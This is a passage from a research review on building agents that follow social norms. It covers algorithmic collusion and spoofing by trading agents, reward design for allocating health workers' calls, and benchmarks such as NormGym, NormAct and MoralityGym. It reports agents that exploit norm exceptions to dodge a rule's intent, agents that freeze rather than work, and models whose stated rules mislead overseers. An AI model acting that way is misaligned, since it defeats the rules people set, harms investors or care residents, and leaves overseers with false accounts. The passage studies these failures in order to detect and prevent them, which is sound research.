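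Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, are more sceptical. They copy a running market, force one agent to cheat in the copy, and compare how its rival behaves in the two versions. In a trading market with moderate noise, Q-learning agents came 86% of the way to the cartel's level of restraint, but the rival never reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. With less noise, the rival reacted weakly and cheating was still profitable. The agents did punish cheating in a game where two firms set prices, because each could see the other's price directly.

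Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but they never punished cheating. Models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts. Both kinds could earn the same cartel-like profit when paired with copies of themselves. However, only the second kind could enforce it, and only in four of nine training runs, so profits alone do not show whether anyone is enforcing a cartel.

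A regulator needs to know which mechanism is at work, because the remedy for one does not fix the other. Hiding past prices removes the agents' means of punishment, and better estimates of what untried orders would have earned can correct a learning error.

Both mechanisms are hard to prevent with a norm component, because the traders do harm by trading too gently. Market prices then reflect less of what informed traders know, and other investors pay for the extra profits. A component that checks one trader's orders would detect no violation. A component that rewards moderation, like the fairness component in the brokerage example, could make the problem worse if every firm installed one.

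Trading agents do not always learn to collude. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), an agent trained to beat a particular competitor took much of that competitor's business and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, which is good for customers. By contrast, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders kept their rewards above the competitive level, particularly where the grid's limited capacity constrained the market. The paper presents this result as a warning rather than conclusive evidence. The runs by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading rounds to settle, so a firm could hardly reproduce them by letting agents learn in a live market and would have to train them in a simulator first.

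In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and these algorithms have none. This is a fair point about the word, although other investors lose the same amount with or without an agreement. The lack of an agreement also matters legally. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach algorithms that settle on the same outcome without one.

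Firms that buy their components from the same supplier may add to the risk. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders identical algorithms, and they say this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't necessary for either. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a market can absorb individual traders' mistakes if they are independent, but that agents running the same model may make the same mistakes. A popular norm component would likewise spread its errors to the agents that use it.

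### Sharing energy and health workers' time

Allocation problems make the conflict between parties explicit, because whatever one party receives is unavailable to the others. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) studies a simulated neighbourhood whose members share electricity. Each learning agent chooses quantities, such as how much energy to consume and how much to buy. With 1,001 possible levels each, these two decisions alone have more than a million combinations. The paper's algorithms therefore learn a smaller set of representative situations and actions, and keep Q-values only for those.

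They were mainly concerned that a society's ethics change over time. They put the ethical considerations in the reward function, changed that function during the simulation, and report that their agents adapted and did better than standard learning algorithms. This is an alternative to retraining a composed agent whenever a norm changes, but somebody still has to notice the change and rewrite the reward. Each agent learned a single policy, so the study combined ethical considerations only through rewards.

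AJAR, a framework that Alcaraz helped to develop, also combines rewards. It assigns a judging agent to each moral value, such as environmental sustainability. Each judge scores the learner's behaviour, and a formula merges the scores and the task reward into one number. People can inspect the separate judgements, but the learner receives only that number, so the formula determines how much sustainability counts relative to the other values and the task.

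*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn people's requests into reward functions. Its main test concerns ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers weekly voice messages about health. Health workers can telephone only some of the women to encourage them to keep listening. In the simulation, they could call 210 of 2,100 women each week for 12 weeks. A standard formula estimates how much a call to each woman would increase the total reward, and the workers call the women with the highest estimates. Changing the reward function therefore changes who gets a call.

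A typical request was to prioritise both women with low incomes and older women. The system handles it in three steps:

1. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions as computer code.
2. A simulator estimates how much each candidate would help each group, as a percentage change from the current policy.
3. A rule chosen by the user picks one candidate. It can maximise the sum of the gains, their product, or the gain of the group that benefits least.

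If one candidate raises the two groups' benefits by 30% and 2%, and another raises both by 12%, the sum selects the first and the other two rules select the second. In an earlier system, the language model made this choice itself and sometimes picked a candidate that was worse for both groups than another on the list.

Using percentages removes the arbitrary units, but it also favours groups with low totals. Ten extra weeks of listening are a 10% gain for a group that now listens for 100 weeks in total, but a 1% gain for a group that listens for 1,000. A group's total may be low because its members benefit little or because it has few members. A health programme may want to favour groups whose members benefit little, but it has less reason to favour small groups.

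With the sum rule, the new system raised the benefits of the prioritised groups by a combined 13.1%, compared with 6.8% for the earlier system. These figures rely on artificial estimates of how health workers' calls affected the women, because the workers had made too few calls to measure the real effects. The data on the women's incomes, education, ages and listening habits were real. The requests came from templates, and no health worker or mother judged the results. The system selects one reward function and derives one policy from it, so it doesn't combine policies either.

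### Who counts as a stakeholder

A request to help one group can harm another that nobody mentioned. When the earlier language-model system prioritised women with low incomes, highly educated women benefited less than before. Verma and colleagues added requests to leave the distribution of benefits unchanged for every characteristic the user had not named. Their measure of unintended shifts fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the prioritised groups gained 15.4% instead of 13.1%. With the same requests, the earlier system's shifts hardly decreased and its gains disappeared.

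Oddly, the prioritised groups did better after the system had more demands to satisfy. This suggests that the simulator's estimates were only a rough guide to the benefits the researchers later measured. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much moderate errors in the estimates can worsen the choice. For example, if every estimate is between 90% and 111% of the true value, the selected candidate achieves at least 81% of the best possible result under the user's rule.

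The extra requests protect only groups that the data can identify. The programme recorded income, education and age, so the system could not check whether a change had harmed women who speak a minority language or share a phone.

In trading, whether an action seems acceptable can depend on whose interests are counted. Byrd's spoofing agent took money from the ten traders who read the order book, but the other 1,000 traders gained on average, probably because those ten had been exploiting them. If every trader had a vote, a majority might well approve of the spoofing. The ban on spoofing protects people's ability to trust the orders they see, which no individual trader's profit measures. A designer who builds one component for each party could easily leave it out.

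### Parties who misstate their preferences

When an agent divides something valuable according to people's preferences, those people have a reason to misstate what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies to AI training a standard definition of a strategyproof method, which is one where nobody can get a better result by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows each person to gain at most a small amount ε by lying.

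The rules that composed agents use are not strategyproof in general, so a party can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences. Which misreport helps depends on the rule. Suppose two households share 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from a community battery, and each actually gets the same benefit from every kWh.

| Rule | What B gets if both are honest | B's false report | What B then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
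| Highest sum of benefits | Any amount, since all splits tie | Each kWh is worth twice as much | 10 kWh |
| Best for the worst-off | 5 kWh | Each kWh is worth half as much | 6.7 kWh |
| Highest product of benefits | 5 kWh | The first 6 kWh are worth nothing | 8 kWh |

The product rule ignores the scale of each household's benefits, so B gains nothing by exaggerating them. But B can still gain by lying about their pattern, for instance by claiming to own a machine that needs 6 kWh before it will start. If B claimed a threshold of 9 kWh, it would get 9.5 kWh.

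A party can also gain influence by adding options to the list, without lying about its preferences. In the brokerage example, a trading desk that wanted the aggressive trade could propose the manipulative order. Nobody would select it, but including it would change the result of the vote in the desk's favour.

Alamdari and colleagues point out that inferring preferences from behaviour makes lying harder, but a company or a piece of software may lose little by acting out a lie. A household's battery controller could waste energy for a week to appear needy, then receive a larger share for a year. Spoofers likewise place orders to mislead the order-reading traders, who infer demand from the orders that others place. An agent that learns norms or preferences by watching people who stand to gain from its decisions can be misled in the same way.

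Checking reports against facts is often more practical than looking for a perfect rule. For example, an inspector can find out whether a household owns the machine. Limiting how much one report can change the allocation would also help, but the allocation would then respond less to people whose needs really are unusual.

### Who answers for the weights

Different markets may need different weights. Byrd cites a 2015 survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, in which 49% of members in China named market fraud or trading practices as the most serious ethical issue in their local market, compared with 36% in Japan and 38% in both Britain and the United States. The survey measured concerns rather than norms, but it suggests that a component trained in one market may have the wrong priorities in another. A firm could keep one norm component per market, but it would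 have to retrain or re-evaluate the composed agent with each one.

The law does not always hold anyone responsible. US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order, and the regulator's guidance excludes reckless trading. Byrd points out that an agent that learns to spoof without anyone intending it may therefore not break the rule. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require detectors for unwanted behaviour, which would give firms a duty they could breach even if nobody intended harm.

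A composed agent can make that duty easier to check. Verma and colleagues keep the choice of welfare rule outside the language model, so a health programme can see which rule it used and how each candidate scored. A brokerage could likewise record the units, the weights, the list of available actions and who approved them. If the agent traded aggressively, an investigator could tell whether the cause was a low weight on fairness, a change of units or an extra action on the list.

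Such records would not reveal collusion, because each firm's log would contain a reasonable weight and lawful orders. Only an exchange or a regulator can see all the firms' orders together. Even the combined orders may not be enough to detect collusion, since Tran and Yu's test requires running copies of the agents in a market where one of them cheats. For this test, firms would have to give the regulator working copies of their agents, not just a list of the weights.

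## Testing whether the composed agent follows the norms

A record of an agent's weights and available actions shows how engineers built it, but not whether it follows the norms. The two obvious measures of norm-following, the task score and the number of violations, can both be misleading.

Li and colleagues ran into both problems with NormGym, their simulated community with hidden norms. They trained ordinary Q-learning agents with neural networks to reach two goals in a café. Agents trained without penalties had 100% task success but finished without breaking the norm in only 6.7% of episodes. The researchers then penalized collisions and norm violations, setting the penalty for each violation at twice the reward for a goal. The new agents stood still on 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they never moved. Their task success fell to 10.7%, and they finished without a violation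 in 8.0% of episodes. An agent that stands still breaks few rules about movement, so counting violations alone would have missed this failure. It shows in joint success, which is the share of episodes in which the agent finishes its task and breaks no norm.

Short tests can also miss violations. If the care robot delivers 100 meals without blocking the television, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). With 20 residents and three meals a day, a 3% rate would mean almost two violations a day.

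### A test procedure

The care home could test its robot in six steps.

1. Run each component alone. The norm policy should keep the norm even if the meals arrive cold. If it blocks the television, the engineers have learned the wrong norm, and a better arbiter will not help. If the meal policy is slow when it has no norms to follow, the task training has failed.
2. Run the composed agent in the same situations, then replace its arbiter with one that picks components at random. If the random arbiter does as well, the real one has learned nothing useful. If the composed agent breaks a norm in places where the norm policy alone would not, the arbiter may be switching too late. If it stands still, it may be stuck in an attractor.
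3. Make the norms conflict, for example by having a resident call for help from the far side of the television. The staff should agree on the right answer beforehand. The robot fails if it freezes, changes its mind repeatedly or keeps the trivial norm at the expense of the serious one.
4. Try situations that the demonstrations did not include. A robot that still goes round when the television is off has learned a route instead of the norm. A robot that cuts across with an empty tray has learned the norm too narrowly.
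5. Multiply one component's rewards by ten and retrain whatever depends on them. If the units were arbitrary, the robot should not change its route.
6. Add an option that every component ranks last, such as tipping soup over a resident. If the robot now chooses differently among the other options, its arbiter has the weakness that the "doomsday" button exposed in variance voting.

If the agent can take instructions, telling it the norm outright also helps explain why it broke the norm. If the agent then complies, it had not learned the norm or had not noticed that the norm applied, but if it still doesn't comply, it has trouble acting on the norm or balancing it against the task.

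### Norms the agent has to discover

NormGym covers the fourth step and includes this extra check. Its 50 norms are arbitrary so that a language model cannot recall them from its training data. Some restrict where agents may go, and others restrict when they may move, how they queue or who may use which seats. A newcomer spends 200 steps among five to nine other agents, at least one of which breaks the norm, and sees a red cross at each violation. It must then act on its final belief about the norm, without further learning. In every test episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm.

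| Agent | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |

(Task success gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm. People reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. In a layout the agents had not seen, Claude Opus 5 still reached 51.3%.

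In a further test of whether agents confuse habits with norms, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the background agents an unrelated habit that nobody punished. The model never treated the habit as the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. This is encouraging, although the clear public sanctions made the distinction easier than it would be in a care home, where a resident may show disapproval only by sighing.

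*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three multimodal language models follow familiar norms, such as waiting in a queue, staying out of private rooms and washing used dishes. Each of the 550 simulated scenes, shown in first person, had an ordinary goal that the model could reach with or without breaking a norm, and the instructions did not mention the norm. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. None of them returned a shared object or washed a used dish as the norm required.

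Naming the general type of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. The models failed to recognise the norm in 47.3% of trials without hints, but in only 12.5% when given the exact rule. Meanwhile, the share of trials in which they sacrificed either the goal or the norm to the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A better norm component would therefore expose more of the conflicts that an arbiter has to resolve.

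Zhao and colleagues also compared ways to help one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro. Descriptions of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of a norm, raised its compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised it only to 24.5%. The model apparently already had the norms but failed to detect when they applied. For a care robot, this suggests that detecting who is watching the television may matter more than adding rules.

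The scenes are short and synthetic. The norms are not universal, so a model that lacks the right norm for one community might do well in another. But the low scores are hard to attribute to cultural differences, because the same models often complied once they had the rule.

### Norms in a fixed order

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when norms conflict, using 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent has to reach a goal square while trolleys threaten people, animals or robots, and it can pull levers or push someone onto the track.

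The designer ranks the norms in a Morality Chain, and the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for each norm. The overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has the weight

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer considers meaningful. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher norm has a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. An improvement of one percentage point on that norm is worth 2, which is more than perfect compliance with the lower norm can add. With six norms, as in one of the rankings Rosen and colleagues use, the top norm outweighs the bottom one by about 21 billion to one.

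In one scenario, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it diverts the trolley, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. The table shows the formula's results for both possible rankings.

| Action | Deaths | Score if "do not push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
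| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, almost the same as one that saves two of them. The overall score is therefore nearly useless for checking the lower-ranked norms, so testers should read the separate score that MoralityGym also gives for each norm.

Rosen and colleagues compared five agents on 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. Two of the agents, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), used safe reinforcement learning, which maximises the task reward while trying to keep a moral cost below a limit. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty during training, and CPO restricts each update to the policy.

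| Agent | Average of the 14 scores | Standard lever problem | Push or divert, with the agent also at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on task reward minus moral cost | 0.91 | 0.935 | 0.996 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.297 | 0.955 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.625 |
| Trained on task reward only | 0.23 | 0.037 | 0.192 |

Random actions beat PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of the 14 combinations. This may be because both safe methods had a cost limit of zero, which no policy can meet if somebody comes to harm whatever the agent does. *MoralityGym* (2026), the extended version of the paper, lists this limit in its training settings.

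The random agent scores 0.955 in the last column, so a high score does not necessarily show that an agent has learned the norms. The top norm there forbids harming a person by pushing, and an agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone in front of a trolley. The best agent's scores should also be read with some caution, because the moral cost in its training used the same norms and weights as the test. They show that an agent can learn a ranking that somebody has turned into a reward, which is easier than discovering the norms.

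A fixed ranking also leaves out much of what makes moral conflicts hard. Because the score for deaths cannot fall below 0, a top-ranked ban on pushing outweighs any number of deaths. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order cannot represent tragic dilemmas, in which the conflicting norms have equal force. The training penalty counts a forbidden act only the first time it happens in an episode. An agent that has already pushed one person therefore receives no further penalty under that norm for pushing a second, although any further deaths still count under the norm about harm.

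None of these three studies tested an agent composed of separately trained policies, so they provide no direct evidence about orchestrators, voting or merged language models. The best agent in MoralityGym is a single policy trained on a combined reward, which is the main alternative to composition. The closest example of a composed agent uses NormPredictor, a small model that Zhao and colleagues trained to look at a scene and describe the norm that applies. Passing its descriptions to Gemini 3 Pro raised compliance from 21.6% to 50.2%, and joint success from 19.5% to 46.0%. But NormPredictor does not propose actions, and Gemini makes every decision.

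MoralityGym would be the easiest of the three to adapt, because it reports violations of each norm separately. An engineer could train one component per norm and compare several arbiters on the same components.

### Using exceptions to avoid a norm

An agent can finish its task without violating a norm and still defeat the norm's purpose. Suppose the care home allows the robot to cut in front of the television when a meal is running late. The robot could learn to linger in the kitchen until the meal is late, then take the shortcut. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent causes an exception to a norm, or waits for one as the simulated taxi did, and then does what the norm would otherwise forbid.

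People do this too. Dog adoptions rose during the Covid lockdowns, partly because dog owners could go outside. Alcaraz argues that people are entitled to adopt a dog for that reason, but that artificial agents have no such rights and should respect the intent of a norm.

The formal definition covers any step at which an exception applies and the agent does not do what the norm asks, unless it has a good excuse. There are two possible excuses:

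- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent had no route to its goal that complied with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and every other compliant route to that goal would have caused it too.

(As worded, the definition requires both conditions, but Alcaraz's examples treat either as enough.)

To prevent norm avoidance, the agent learns separate Q-values for violations, exceptions and non-compliance, where non-compliance includes departures from a norm that an exception permits. It counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz proposes three versions, all based on lexicographic selection:

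- The basic version first minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward.
- The second version also tries to reach its goals and to comply with norms even when an exception applies, before it considers reward. It will take a detour if one exists.
- The third version also excuses exceptions that the agent caused on a compliant route to another goal.

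Alcaraz tested the three versions on six tiny environments. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. An agent that maximises reward waits at the stop to collect more passengers and then speeds, while all three versions leave on time. The reward-maximising agent behaved correctly in one of the six environments, and the three versions did so in four, five and all six.

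The environments cover the combinations of conditions in the definition, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the third version implements the definition. That version's extra excuse could also become a loophole. If the care robot had a second goal of chatting with residents, it could chat until the meal was late and then cut across. Designers must also write down each norm's exceptions and label the agent's goals, which is difficult when the norms are implicit. Alcaraz adds that two agents could cooperate by triggering exceptions for each other, which none of the versions would detect.

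A care home can look for norm avoidance without these methods by comparing how often exceptions arise for the robot and for the staff. If 5% of the meals that staff deliver are late and 40% of the robot's are, the home could suspend the exception for late meals for a week. If the robot's meals then arrive on time, the exception was probably causing the delays.

### What the arbiter's log can show

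An overseer can use a log of the arbiter's choices to find late switches or to see that the norm component is repeatedly outvoted. But a component can be in control without changing what the agent does. Suppose the meal policy and the norm policy propose the same action on 95 of 100 steps. If the log shows the norm policy in control on 95 steps, those could be exactly the steps on which the two agreed. To rule this out, the log also has to include the action each component proposed.

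A count of violations also cannot distinguish a norm that the agent obeyed from one that an exception suspended, so the robot that lingers in the kitchen would have a count of zero. The log should therefore record, for each norm, whether the agent kept it, broke it or acted under an exception, and what triggered the exception.

A norm that the agent never learned or noticed will not appear in the log. When the models in NormAct failed to detect that a norm applied, they had no conflict to resolve, so an arbiter's log would have recorded an ordinary success. Finding such failures requires an independent record, such as residents' complaints or a staff member's observations of the room.

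Written explanations from a language model can mislead as well. Li and colleagues examined the rules in the models' final beliefs about the hidden norms. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful model, but 43% of the rules it stated had no basis in the true norm and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. An overseer who trusted that list would misjudge what the model had learned.

Replaying a logged situation in a simulator, with and without the robot's norm component, is more informative than reading the log alone. If the robot crosses in front of the television both times, the norm component had no effect on that decision, whatever vote the log recorded for it.
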